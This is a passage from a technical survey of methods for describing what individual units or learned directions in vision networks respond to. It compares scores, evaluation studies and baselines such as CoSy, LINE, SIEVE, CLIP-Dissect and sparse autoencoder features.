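Both of CoSy's scores, inverse AUC and MAD, fail the missing labels test. Suppose the pet unit has an activation of 5 on dogs, 4 on cats and 0 on everything else, and CoSy uses the six photographs as its control set. Pictures generated from "dog" all show dogs, while half of those generated from "pet" show dogs and half show cats. Counting ties as half, the scores are:

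| Description | CoSy AUC | CoSy MAD | Correlation on the six photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | **0.83** | **1.03** | 0.80 |
| pet | 0.71 | 0.84 | **0.99** |

"Dog" scores highest under CoSy, as it does in LINE's search for the highest mean activation. Under correlation, the unit's high activation on the cat photograph counts as evidence that "dog" is incomplete, because that image contains no dog, but CoSy does not use the photograph.

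Calculating CoSy's score as a correlation or an IoU would not help. Each generated picture counts as an example of the description, and each control photograph counts as an image without it. But two of the six photographs show unlabelled dogs. With IoU, the unit's response to these dogs would count as evidence against "dog", even though it supports the description. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore consider scores that are unaffected by missing labels the right choice for generated images. The drawback is that these scores are also unaffected by the labels that a narrow description leaves out.

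One solution is to measure precision and recall on different images. Huang and colleagues did the equivalent for language models, measuring precision on generated texts and recall on existing texts labelled by a model, then combining the two into an F1 score. For vision, Oikarinen and colleagues suggest using generated images for precision and human ratings of top-activating images for recall. These two measurements are biased in opposite directions. Another option is to have a model estimate whether the concept is present in each image, including the control photographs.

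They also tried combining AUC and inverse AUC by taking their harmonic mean, as F1 does with recall and precision. The combination passed the tests on simulated units. On the ImageNet classifier with broader categories, its result for ranking known concepts was 0.90 when the labels came from the dataset, better than either score alone. With labels estimated by SigLIP, the result was 0.66, below the 0.69 for ordinary AUC. The combination is promising, but not yet a replacement for correlation.

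### How many images a reliable score needs

All these scores are estimates from a particular set of images. In one example from Yan and colleagues, CLIP-Dissect labelled the same ResNet-50 unit "python", "sculpture" or "reptiles" depending on how many probing images it used, from 100 to 50,000.

The guarantee from Yan and colleagues in the introduction rests on limits to how far each such estimate can be from the true value for the source of the images. With n probing images, N concepts and a failure probability of δ, the errors for all concepts stay below

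√(ln(2N/δ) / (2n)) for accuracy, and

√(ln(2N/δ) / (2ρ(1 − ρ)n)) for AUC,

where ρ is the share of images that contain the concept. AUC here is the version that INVERT uses.

With 50,000 images, 3,000 concepts and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), ln(2 × 3,000/0.05) is about 11.7, and the bound for accuracy is √(11.7/100,000), or about 0.01. If a concept appears in one image in a thousand, ρ(1 − ρ) is about 0.001 and the bound for AUC is √(11.7/100), or about 0.34. The AUC bound is larger because only about 50 of the images contain the concept. Both bounds apply to the error in a single score. The concept that a method chooses can be worse than the best one in the set by up to twice the bound, because the method may overestimate the chosen concept's score and underestimate the best one's.

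This doesn't make accuracy the better score. In the earlier example of a rare concept, deleting half the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.0005, much less than the possible error of 0.01.

The error bound for IoU depends on how many images activate the unit, contain the concept or both. In their simulations, Yan and colleagues counted a unit as active on the top 5% of images. In a dataset of 50,000, that is 2,500 images, which gives a bound of about 0.05. If the concept appears in only 50 images, its IoU can't exceed 50/2,500, or 0.02, so the possible error is larger than the highest possible score. A stricter activation threshold could allow a higher IoU, but the bound would be looser because fewer images would count.

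The bounds hold for any unit and any concept, so the real errors are usually smaller. In simulations with a rare concept, AUC was much less reliable than IoU or accuracy. But on the output units of a real ResNet-50, AUC did much better than in the simulations once there were enough images. Yan and colleagues suspect this is because these units separate their own class from the others especially well.

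A firm guarantee needs many images of the concept. Lowering the AUC bound to 0.05 in the example above would require about 2,300 of them, or about 2.3 million images in total if the concept appears in one in a thousand. A researcher could instead deliberately add photographs of the concept, but the guarantee would then apply to the new mixture of images, not the original source.

### Resampling the probing dataset

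Yan and colleagues also developed a practical check called Bootstrap Explanation, which works with any description method that chooses from a fixed concept set. It samples images at random from the probing dataset, with replacement, to make a new dataset of the same size, so some images appear several times and others not at all. The description method then labels the unit using this new dataset. The procedure repeats these steps 100 times, then collects labels, starting with the most frequent, until they account for at least 95 of the runs.

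Suppose the 100 runs produce "heron" 60 times, "bird" 25 times, "lake" 12 times and "reeds" 3 times. "Heron" and "bird" account for 85 runs, so the set also needs "lake", which brings the total to 97. A reader who sees all three labels knows that "heron" is uncertain and that the main alternative, "bird", is a broader term for the same thing.

The researchers applied this to Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect on three networks. The table shows how often the most frequent label appeared, and how many labels were needed to account for 90% of the runs:

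| Network | Most frequent label, Network Dissection | Most frequent label, CLIP-Dissect | Labels needed, Network Dissection | Labels needed, CLIP-Dissect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79% | 67% | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 91% | 51% | 1.3 | 5.9 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 28% | 54% | 7.0 | 5.6 |

Resampling images from the same dataset changes the label in a third of CLIP-Dissect's runs on a ResNet-50. Network Dissection is more stable on two of the networks, which Yan and colleagues attribute to its use of where in the image the activation occurs. But on ConvNeXt-Base, its most frequent label appears in only 28% of the runs. The check takes little extra computation because the network processes each image only once. For CLIP-Dissect, 100 repetitions added about 30% to the running time.

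Yan and colleagues also give a lower bound on the probability that the set contains the right concept. The bound assumes that the right concept is on the list and scores higher than every other concept by some margin. If a unit responds equally to ships and cars, neither concept has that margin. The calculation also treats the 100 runs as independent, although they all reuse the same images. If the original dataset favours the wrong concept, most of the runs will too. A method that labelled every unit "depictions" would also be perfectly stable. The sets are therefore better evidence of how stable a label is than of whether it is right.

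Resampling also can't add images that the dataset lacks. For example, the unit in the pneumonia network responds to one hospital's markings. If all the X-rays with lung opacity in the probing dataset came from that hospital, and all the others came from elsewhere, "lung opacity" would match the unit's activations in every resampled dataset. Its correlation would be high and its set would contain a single label. To find the mistake, someone would have to add X-rays of healthy lungs from the same hospital, or X-rays with lung opacity from another one.

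## The common baselines compared, 2024 to 2026

New description methods usually come with a table in which they outperform some of the same eight baselines: Network Dissection, MILAN, INVERT, CLIP-Dissect, FALCON, Describe-and-Dissect, MAIA and Linear Explanations. The strongest baseline varies from table to table, and most tables leave out several of the eight.

*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the methods by their source of concept knowledge: labelled images, a language model that writes the description, or a model like CLIP. The table below adds what each method returns and how it picks a description. The times are for describing all 2,048 units in the last block of a ResNet-50 on one graphics processor.

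| Method | Needs, besides activations | Returns | Chooses by | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | Images with outlined concepts | One label | IoU | 1 hour |
| INVERT | Images with class labels | A label or formula | AUC | 1 hour |
| MILAN | A captioner trained on people's descriptions of units | A phrase | Mutual information | 1 hour |
| Describe-and-Dissect | A captioner, a language model and an image generator | A phrase | Activation ranks on generated pictures | 55 hours |
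| MAIA | A large model that reads images and runs tools | A phrase | The model's own judgement | 255 hours |
| CLIP-Dissect | CLIP and a word list | One label | Soft WPMI | 5 minutes |
| FALCON | CLIP and a large caption collection | Several words | Average CLIP similarity | Not measured |
| Linear Explanations | Class labels, or SigLIP and a word list | A weighted sum | Correlation | 1 hour |

*CoSy* calls MILAN, FALCON and CLIP-Dissect "open-vocabulary", which can mislead because a CLIP-Dissect user still has to supply the list of words. Zaigrajew and colleagues call a method "free-form" only if it generates its own text.

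### The 2026 crowdsourced study

*Beyond Top Activations*, presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, compares the methods by correlation, using people's judgments of whether a concept is present in an image. Earlier human studies measured little more than recall.

One judgement on Amazon Mechanical Turk costs $0.004, so having three raters judge all 50,000 images would cost $600 for a single description of a single unit. A small random sample would be cheaper but would probably miss rare concepts. If a concept appears in one image in a thousand, there is an 84% chance that none of 180 random images will show it.

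The researchers therefore chose images that matter more to the result. They drew each image x with probability

q(x) = 0.8·s(x) + 0.2·p(x),

where p(x) is the same for every image and s(x) is proportional to the size of the product of two numbers. One is the unit's activation and the other is SigLIP's estimate that the concept is present, both measured in standard deviations from their mean. Images with a large product have the most influence on the correlation.

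Each chosen image then gets weight p(x)/q(x), which corrects for the uneven sampling. An image with 50 times its usual chance of selection gets a weight of 1/50. The uniform part of the formula gives every image at least a fifth of its usual chance, so no weight exceeds 5 and no single draw can dominate the estimate.

This works best when SigLIP recognises the concept. In a simulation with 180 images per unit, the average error fell from 68% to 9% of the true correlation for concepts that SigLIP detected almost perfectly. For concepts it could hardly detect, the error was 27% with either kind of sampling.

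### Combining the votes

The researchers estimate that raters also make mistakes in about 23% of their judgements. At that rate, a majority of three raters is wrong 13% of the time. For a concept that appears in 50 of 50,000 images, majority votes on the whole dataset would correctly mark about 43 images as containing it and wrongly mark about 6,700.

To allow for this, the researchers used Bayes' rule. If k of m raters say yes, each errs with probability η, and the concept had a probability π of being present before anyone voted, then the probability that it is present is

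π(1 − η)^k·η^(m−k) / [π(1 − η)^k·η^(m−k) + (1 − π)·η^k·(1 − η)^(m−k)].

They tried two choices of π. One is a flat 5% for every image, and the other is SigLIP's estimate for that image. With three raters and η = 0.23, the formula gives:

| Yes votes | Majority vote | Flat prior of 5% | SigLIP estimate of 1% | SigLIP estimate of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.0003 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.003 | 0.54 |
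| 2 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.99 |

If SigLIP estimates the probability at 1%, even three yes votes raise it to only 27%. The version with SigLIP therefore combines human and machine judgement, and SigLIP's estimate can outweigh the human votes.

*Beyond Top Activations* reports that its sampling method reduces the number of images needed by a factor of about 13, and its aggregation method reduces the ratings needed per image by a factor of about 3. Together they make the evaluation about 40 times cheaper, so the whole study cost $2,160 instead of roughly $90,000.

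### What the raters found

The researchers first scored eight versions of the methods automatically, using only SigLIP. They restricted every method, including Linear Explanations, to one concept per unit. Human raters then evaluated five methods on 100 units from the last block of a ResNet-50 and 100 from the last block of a ViT-B/16 vision transformer, both trained on ImageNet. This produced 1,000 unit-description pairs, each with 180 images and three raters per image.

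The table shows the average correlations. "RN" is the ResNet-50 and "ViT" the transformer.

| Method | SigLIP only, RN | SigLIP only, ViT | People + SigLIP, RN | People + SigLIP, ViT | People, flat prior, RN | People, flat prior, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations (SigLIP) | 0.241 | 0.297 | 0.180 | 0.245 | 0.126 | 0.102 |
| Linear Explanations (dataset labels) | 0.179 | 0.270 | – | – | – | – |
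| CLIP-Dissect | 0.190 | 0.185 | 0.136 | 0.157 | 0.102 | 0.093 |
| INVERT | 0.187 | 0.134 | 0.147 | 0.117 | 0.098 | 0.064 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.153 | 0.105 | 0.118 | 0.090 | 0.101 | 0.069 |
| MAIA | 0.140 | 0.150 | 0.099 | 0.126 | 0.088 | 0.056 |
| Network Dissection | 0.124 | 0.034 | – | – | – | – |
| MILAN | 0.092 | 0.019 | – | – | – | – |

Linear Explanations comes first in every column, but even its best result with human raters, a correlation of 0.2, explains only 4% of the variation in a unit's activations. Some units have much more accurate descriptions than average, especially in the transformer, where several had descriptions with correlations above 0.5. One of these units seems to activate only on ibexes and mountain goats. The researchers found no such units in the ResNet-50, where one unit, for example, responds to both trains and invertebrates.

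The two most expensive methods, MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect, didn't beat the simpler ones. *Beyond Top Activations* attributes this to overly specific descriptions and uneven quality. For one unit, MAIA gave the best description, "Vibrant Green Elements in Nature", but it sometimes returned "Undetermined Selectivity", which raters can't check against a picture.

The transformer scores for Network Dissection and MILAN aren't a fair measure of either method. Both methods require a map of where in the image a unit is active, but the transformer units had only one number per image. The researchers set every position in the map to that number, and acknowledge that the methods weren't meant to work this way.

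### How secure the lead of Linear Explanations is

Linear Explanations chooses concepts by correlation, which is also how the study scores them. The researchers attribute its success to this, since it was the only method they tested that tries to explain the full range of activations. This is a reasonable advantage if a description is meant to predict how a unit responds to ordinary images, but it would be a poor reason to prefer the method for finding what activates a unit most.

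The role of SigLIP is more worrying because it supplies the concept labels for the leading version of Linear Explanations and is also used to score the automated test. Oikarinen and Weng originally used different SigLIP models for labeling and scoring, but the 2026 study appears to use the same one for both.

The version with dataset labels scored slightly below CLIP-Dissect and INVERT on the ResNet-50, so the lead there depends on SigLIP's labels. It stayed well ahead of both on the transformer. SigLIP's labels might also be better than the dataset's.

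Human ratings should resolve this question, but SigLIP also influences most of the results based on them. With SigLIP's estimates as the prior, Linear Explanations led CLIP-Dissect by 0.088 on the transformer. With the flat prior, the lead shrank to 0.008, which could easily be chance (p = 0.43). On the ResNet-50, the lead over CLIP-Dissect shrank from 0.045 to 0.024 (p = 0.06). The leads over INVERT, Describe-and-Dissect and MAIA remained statistically significant on both networks.

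The flat prior leaves more of the raters' noise in the result, so it isn't simply the more trustworthy option. Raters in the main study agreed with one another only slightly more than chance. On ten test units with known ImageNet concepts, people alone needed about 800 judgements per unit to match the accuracy of SigLIP alone, and the main study collected 540. Those test concepts were unusually clear, though, which suits SigLIP.

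Bouanani and colleagues, who didn't develop Linear Explanations, also found it ahead of CLIP-Dissect on correlation, although CSP's labels did better on generated pictures. Members of the 2026 study's team developed CLIP-Dissect, Describe-and-Dissect and Linear Explanations, but Describe-and-Dissect came near the bottom, so the results don't favour all of the team's methods.

### CoSy and LINE

*CoSy* compared older methods in 2024, using generated images. It found large differences in quality, with descriptions of lower layers generally less accurate than those of higher ones. Zaigrajew and colleagues name INVERT and CLIP-Dissect as the top baselines on that benchmark. They say that FALCON did badly because it crops images.

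INVERT had some advantages in CoSy's comparison. It chooses labels by AUC, one of CoSy's two scores, although INVERT calculates it on photographs instead of generated pictures. Bykov, Kopf and Höhne worked on both the method and the benchmark. CoSy also raised the scores of INVERT and CLIP-Dissect by adding ImageNet and Places365 class names to the lists of labels they choose from.

When Zaigrajew and colleagues tested LINE in 2026, they removed these extra names. INVERT then chose from the 1,000 ImageNet class names, which LINE also uses to start its search, while CLIP-Dissect chose from 20,000 common words. They tested 100 units in each of six networks. The table groups their results into four ResNets and two vision transformers:

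| | LINE | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT | Describe-and-Dissect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoSy AUC, ResNets | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| CoSy AUC, transformers | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Correlation, ResNets | 0.056 | 0.032 | 0.033 | 0.058 |
| Correlation, transformers | 0.029 | 0.008 | 0.024 | 0.010 |

LINE clearly scores best on CoSy's AUC. It also ranks first overall on correlation, but only because of its results on the transformers. On the ResNets, LINE and Describe-and-Dissect have correlations too close to tell which is better, and Describe-and-Dissect scores higher on both ResNets trained on scenes.

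But the Describe-and-Dissect results on transformers are unreliable. Zaigrajew and colleagues found a bug in how the method's code crops images for these networks, and ran the comparison without fixing it. They don't expect a fix to close the gap with LINE, because Describe-and-Dissect also did worse on convolutional networks (the ResNets). That argument works for AUC, where the gap on the ResNets is large, but not for correlation, where there is no gap.

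LINE also searches for something very close to what CoSy measures, and it uses the same image generator. Zaigrajew and colleagues say they designed LINE's score to align with CoSy, and suggest that future versions might work better in practice if they targeted measures such as correlation. Across their units, higher CoSy scores were only weakly associated with higher correlation.

LINE also seems better than INVERT at choosing among known names, which suggests that the match with CoSy isn't the whole explanation. Without its search and with the same class names, LINE still scored higher than INVERT on AUC (0.90 against 0.82) and correlation (0.045 against 0.024). The correlation measure involves no generated pictures.

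### SIEVE

Ji and colleagues report the largest lead of all. They compared the methods by activation rate, their own measure based on generated pictures. For the last layer before the class scores in an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, the results were:

| Method | Mean activation rate |
|---|---|
| SIEVE | 86.3% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 57.9% |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 51.5% |
| WWW | 50.2% |
| FALCON | 46.3% |
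| MILAN | 46.1% |
| Network Dissection | 45.0% |

SIEVE's concepts are reportedly about 1.5 times as likely to activate their units as those of the best existing method. However, SIEVE's figure covers only the units and labels that pass its own filters, one of which is based on activation rate.

Without selection, clustering or verification, SIEVE's rate was 45.6%, well below CLIP-Dissect's. These filters are part of the method, and a user may prefer fewer, more reliable descriptions. But CLIP-Dissect might also improve a lot if it could drop its worst labels. Ji and colleagues don't report CLIP-Dissect's score with the same filters, so the table can't show whether SIEVE proposes better concepts.

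On the output units, whose correct names are known, SIEVE and CLIP-Dissect were nearly equal, and which one scored higher depended on the word list. With the Broden concepts, CLIP-Dissect's labels were closer to the correct names, with a CLIP similarity of 0.794 against 0.785. With 3,000 common words, SIEVE's labels were closer, at 0.791 against 0.787. Measuring similarity with a second text model gave the same reversal.

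### Why the rankings conflict

Papers disagree about how the baselines rank largely because they score them differently. Describe-and-Dissect came last by AUC on the ResNets tested in the LINE paper, but was level with LINE when scored by correlation. The AUC score uses generated images, which favours narrow labels in a way that correlation doesn't.

Yet even studies that use the same score can disagree. Both *Beyond Top Activations* and LINE's authors measured correlation with SigLIP, on the last layer before the class scores in an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50:

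| Method | *Beyond Top Activations* | Zaigrajew and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.190 | 0.033 |
| INVERT | 0.187 | 0.048 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.153 | 0.066 |

The first set of numbers is two to six times as high as the second, and the order is reversed. The first set covers all 2,048 units and the second covers 100, but sampling alone is unlikely to produce differences this large.

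The order may have reversed because the two teams used SigLIP differently. The first estimated the probability that the concept is present, while the second reports using the similarity between image and label. Similarity also varies among the thousands of images that lack the concept, which would add noise and lower the correlation. The teams also used different versions of Describe-and-Dissect, one with descriptions written by Llama 3.1 and the other by GPT-3.5 Turbo. Neither difference clearly explains the reversal.

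Scores also depend on the number of concepts in a description. In the 2026 study, the correlation for Linear Explanations under SigLIP rose from 0.241 to 0.377 when it could use four or five concepts per ResNet-50 unit. With three concepts, INVERT's correlation rose from 0.187 to 0.234 on the ResNet-50 but fell from 0.134 to 0.110 on the transformer. A comparison between a weighted sum of concepts and a one-word label therefore reflects the length of the description as well as the quality of the method.

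The choice of layer and network can also favour one method over another. Broden's colours, textures and scenes suit lower layers and scene-trained networks better than the layers in the 2026 study. The researchers say Network Dissection might do better on such layers and networks. They also suspect that methods based on language models would do better on sparse autoencoder features, which respond to one thing more often than neurons do and are easier to describe from their top-activating images.

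The comparisons also omit some competing methods. LINE's leaves out MAIA and Linear Explanations, and SIEVE's leaves out MAIA, Linear Explanations and INVERT. The 2026 crowdsourced study omits both of the newer methods and FALCON. A paper can therefore report the best result so far without having tested the method that leads on another measure.

### What a fair comparison needs

All methods should describe the same units, using the same probing images. Methods that choose descriptions from a list of concepts should also get the same list, or researchers should report results with several lists. When Yan and colleagues compared the stability of Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect, they gave both methods the images and concepts from Broden. Broden was made for Network Dissection, so adding a second dataset would make the comparison fairer.

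The images used for scoring should be new to every method, and the model that judges the descriptions shouldn't have helped choose them. At least one score should test whether a description is too broad, and another whether it is too narrow. Single-concept descriptions should be compared with one another, and longer descriptions should be compared separately.

If a method describes only half of the units, researchers should also allow rival methods to be scored on only the half where they are most confident. Researchers could then plot the score against the share of units described. They should fix known bugs before testing a rival method, and also test a constant label, such as "depictions", to measure how an uninformative description scores.

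The cost of human ratings no longer rules out adding LINE and SIEVE to the 2026 study. At $2.16 per description, rating one description from each method for all 200 units would cost about $860. The results with the flat prior would matter most, because SigLIP does not influence them.

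## Single neurons or learned directions, 2018 to 2026

The methods compared in the previous section mostly describe one neuron or channel at a time. If a network spreads its concepts over many neurons, it may be better to describe a direction, a weighted sum of neurons that, like a single neuron, gives one number per image. The rotation experiment in *Network Dissection* compared neurons only with random directions, not with directions found by a search. *Learning dynamics reveal the natural basis of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2026) describes the choice between neurons and directions as a subject of debate.

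### Net2Vec

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, argued that at least some concepts must involve several channels, because a layer usually has far fewer channels than the number of concepts a network needs to interpret a complex scene. To measure how many channels a concept involves, they started from a Broden concept and looked for the channels that detect it, the reverse of neuron description.

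For each concept, Fong and Vedaldi learned one weight per channel. A pixel counts as part of the concept if the weights of the channels active there add up to more than zero. Suppose the weights for "dog" are 1 for a fur channel and −1.5 for a grass channel. A pixel where only the fur channel is active counts as dog, but one where both are active doesn't. They compared this weighted combination with the single channel that best outlined the concept on the training images, and scored both on separate images. In a second test, they used each channel's average activation to decide whether the concept appeared anywhere in the image.

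The table shows the share of concepts for which the combination did at least as well as the best single channel, in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet:

| Task | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlining the concept | 91.6% | 86.8% | 84.0% | 82.3% | 75.7% |
| Detecting it in an image | 87.8% | 90.2% | 85.0% | 87.9% | 88.1% |

The exceptions were mostly concepts with few training images or, in the outlining task, very small objects. In the last layer, outlining worked best with about 8 channels for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) uses a 16-channel version of Net2Vec as a baseline.

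The activation threshold probably explains part of the advantage of combinations in outlining. It keeps each channel's active area small, while a combination can add many small areas together. But combinations also did better at detection, which has no such threshold.

Fong and Vedaldi also found that many channels were each the best single channel for several concepts. Some of this sharing is unavoidable, because the outlining task has 10.7 concepts for every channel in the first layer. In a more informative case, one channel in the last layer responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, which suggests a description like "torso of a farm animal".

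That channel shows why Net2Vec's result doesn't rule out describing neurons. A network could recognise dogs with separate channels for snouts, fur and paws. "Dog" would then need several channels, but each would be easy to describe accurately. The results do show that a channel labelled "dog" is unlikely to contain everything the layer represents about dogs. For many images of a concept, the best single channel wasn't active on the concept at all.

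### Selective units and accuracy

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether units that respond mainly to one class matter more to the network. They studied a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. They measured a unit's selectivity as

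selectivity = (m − r) / (m + r),

where m is its mean activation for the class that activates it most and r is its mean activation over all other classes. A unit that is active for only one class scores 1, and a unit with the same mean for every class scores 0.

They then set each unit to zero and measured how much the network's loss on test images rose. In the digit network, selectivity had a rank correlation of only 0.095 with the rise in loss. In the CIFAR-10 network the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to raise the loss less. Early layers produced most of that negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network, removing selective units also raised the loss no more than removing others.

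Morcos and colleagues concluded that methods based on highly selective units may be misleading. The weak point in this argument for neuron description is that a unit can have a clear description without being selective for a single class. For example, six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes are animals. A unit with an activation of 10 on all six and 0 on the rest has a selectivity of only 0.29, although "animal" describes it perfectly. They partly addressed this by repeating the tests with mutual information, which also counts information about several classes, and got similar results. But they acknowledge that they didn't measure selectivity for features such as stripes or snouts.

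They also average the damage over all classes, which can hide a large loss on one class, as in the ski resort example. The study is good evidence that a clear class preference doesn't make a unit important overall, but weak evidence about whether a description of the unit is accurate.

In the same paper, networks that had memorised randomly shuffled labels lost accuracy faster as units were removed. They were also more sensitive to random noise added to all units at once, which disturbs random directions as well as single neurons. Networks that generalise well therefore seem to depend less on any one direction, whether or not it is a neuron, so the result doesn't favour learned directions over neurons.

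### How a sparse autoencoder makes new units

Principal components, the directions along which a layer's activations vary most, are one alternative to neurons. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025) report in *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* that principal components were significantly easier to interpret than neurons in AlexNet. They also report that, in most layers, removing the highest-variance components damaged accuracy more than removing the highest-variance neurons. The damage is partly a result of the method, because no other set of the same number of directions captures as much of the variation.

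A layer has only as many principal components as neurons, so they can't give every concept its own direction if superposition is common. Sparse autoencoders can, because they learn more features than the layer has neurons. For a layer with activations a, written as a list of numbers, the autoencoder computes each feature as

zⱼ = ReLU(eⱼ · a + bⱼ),

where eⱼ is a learned list of weights and bⱼ a learned constant. It then rebuilds the layer from the features:

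â = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Each d is a direction of length 1 in the layer. Training minimises the squared difference between a and â plus λ(z₁ + z₂ + …), a penalty on active features. The Top-K version drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest features for each input.

An invented layer with two neurons shows what this achieves:

| Image | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
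| Ship | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Car | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Neuron 1 responds to ships and cars, and neuron 2 to dogs and cars. The autoencoder could rebuild the car image from 0.6 of feature 1 and 0.8 of feature 2, which sum to 1.4. A separate car feature reduces the sum to 1, so the penalty favours it. To compute the car feature, the autoencoder adds the two neurons' activations, multiplies by 2.5, subtracts 2.5 and replaces negative results with zero. This gives 0 for the ship and the dog and 1 for the car.

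### Describing learned features

A feature gives one number per image, so most description methods can treat it like a neuron. In tests by Bouanani and colleagues, pictures generated from the labels activated features of a Top-K autoencoder much more strongly than ResNet channels, relative to each unit's highest activation. Features of a standard autoencoder did no better than the channels.

Even the result for Top-K features isn't a controlled comparison with neurons, because the features and the channels came from different networks. Researchers would have to describe the neurons and features of the same layer to separate the effect of the autoencoder from that of the network.

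Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, described autoencoder features from networks for synthetic faces, tissue samples and satellite images. They showed GPT-4.1 images that activated a feature and images that didn't, and asked it for a description. GPT-4.1 then used the description alone to predict which of up to 200 new images activated the feature. The score is F1, and random guessing gives about 50%. The table shows how it changed with the choice of inactive images:

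| Inactive images shown | Faces | Tissue | Satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 67.8% | 67.3% |
| Random | 65.9% | 68.4% | 69.6% |
| Similar real images, better of two versions | 59.7% | 64.1% | 61.8% |
| Generated with the feature turned down | 67.2% | 60.5% | 65.2% |

Showing similar real images as the inactive examples produced worse descriptions than showing no inactive images. This seems to conflict with Bouanani and colleagues' finding that contrastive images help. Meissen and colleagues suggest that real images differing only in the relevant concept are rare. Generated images helped with faces, where a generator can remove a hat or a pair of glasses. They did badly on the other two datasets, partly because it isn't clear what a satellite image of open water should show once the water is removed.

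The top-activating images can also be poor examples of a concept. A feature for weakly stained tissue may activate most on empty slides, because they have very little stain. Choosing examples from a wider range of activations raised the score from about 64% to 70% on tissue images and from about 65% to 71% on satellite images.

To check the scoring method, the researchers also described directions they had trained to detect known facial attributes. These descriptions scored 85% to 88%, about the same as the attributes' real names. The best score for autoencoder features on the same face dataset was about 67%. Some of that gap may arise because the researchers counted a feature as active whenever it was above zero but chose the best threshold for each known attribute. Still, the gap suggests that many autoencoder features have no short description that fits them well. The study did not include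 neurons for comparison.

### What people recognise

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, tested people to compare neurons with learned directions. The directions came from non-negative matrix factorisation, an older technique that approximates a layer's activations as sums of a few patterns with no negative values. For each neuron, the researchers took the 300 images that activated it most, split the whole layer's activations on them into ten patterns, and kept the pattern that was most often the strongest. This gave 80 pairs of a neuron and a related direction in each network, a ResNet-50 and a VGG16.

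In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated the unit, nine that activated it weakly, and two new images. The participant had to choose which new image belonged with the first nine. Each participant completed 40 trials, either all on neurons or all on learned directions. The researchers recruited 481 people online, 392 of whom passed the attention and practice checks.

| Experiment | Neurons | Learned directions |
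|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-50, matched categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, matched categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

Guessing would give 50%. All three differences are statistically significant. Participants could sometimes solve the first version without recognising the pattern. For instance, if all the weakly activating images showed monkeys, they could just reject the new image with a monkey. The researchers therefore matched the categories in later experiments, so that both groups of reference images showed similar kinds of things, but they think this only partly solved the problem.

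In the second experiment, participants recognised the pattern in about 52% of the neuron trials and 70% of the trials with learned directions, assuming they guessed at random whenever they did not recognise it. Learned directions had a substantial advantage, but participants could still see what the images shared in about half of the neuron trials.

The advantage was larger in deeper layers. The learned directions also affected the class score at least as much as the neurons did, so the network does use these clearer patterns. People did better on the ResNet-50 than on the VGG16 with learned directions, but about equally well on both with neurons. The ResNet-50's directions were spread over more neurons, which Colin and colleagues take as a sign of greater superposition, though in the abstract of the 2026 journal version they call the network's representations only "potentially more superposed".

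The study has three weaknesses as a test of descriptions. The images used to find each direction were also in the pool used to test it, which may have made the direction's examples look more alike. The examples came from the 150 images that activated the unit most, so the result doesn't show whether a description would predict weaker activations. Recognising a pattern is also easier than naming it. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, have since proposed a separate test of whether people can describe a feature accurately.

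The result may not hold equally for sparse autoencoders, which the study didn't use. In *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) asked people to predict where autoencoder features from several vision transformers would activate in a new image. Features from self-supervised and foundation models were consistently harder to understand than those from networks trained with labels.

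### The case for neurons

Neurons are part of the trained network, so two researchers who download the same network can check each other's description of neuron 1255. To check a description of a learned feature, they also need the autoencoder that defines it.

Neurons are also the units the network computes with. Oikarinen and Weng call them the simplest units of a network and a building block for understanding the whole. To handle polysemantic neurons, they change the description and keep the neuron as the unit. Their Linear Explanations describes a channel as a weighted sum of concepts, which is almost the reverse of Net2Vec's method of representing a concept as a weighted sum of channels. A researcher who wants to know what a particular neuron contributes to the next layer needs a description of that neuron, even if it responds to several unrelated things.

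The scores of 76% to 79% in the study by Colin and colleagues show that many neurons have a recognisable pattern. The study also reports an earlier finding that most vision models have a substantial number of interpretable units and differ mainly in how many very unclear ones they have. These findings support describing neurons selectively, but not assuming that every neuron deserves a label or that the labelled neurons together cover what the layer represents.

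### The costs of learned features

An autoencoder's copy of a layer is never perfect, and a description of its features leaves out whatever the copy loses. In the invented layer with two neurons, suppose the penalty λ is 0.2. For the car image, training minimizes (1 − z)² + 0.2z, where z is the feature value. The minimum is at z = 0.9, so the penalty makes the copy 10% too weak. Top-K autoencoders avoid this penalty, but they lose information when an image needs more than K features.

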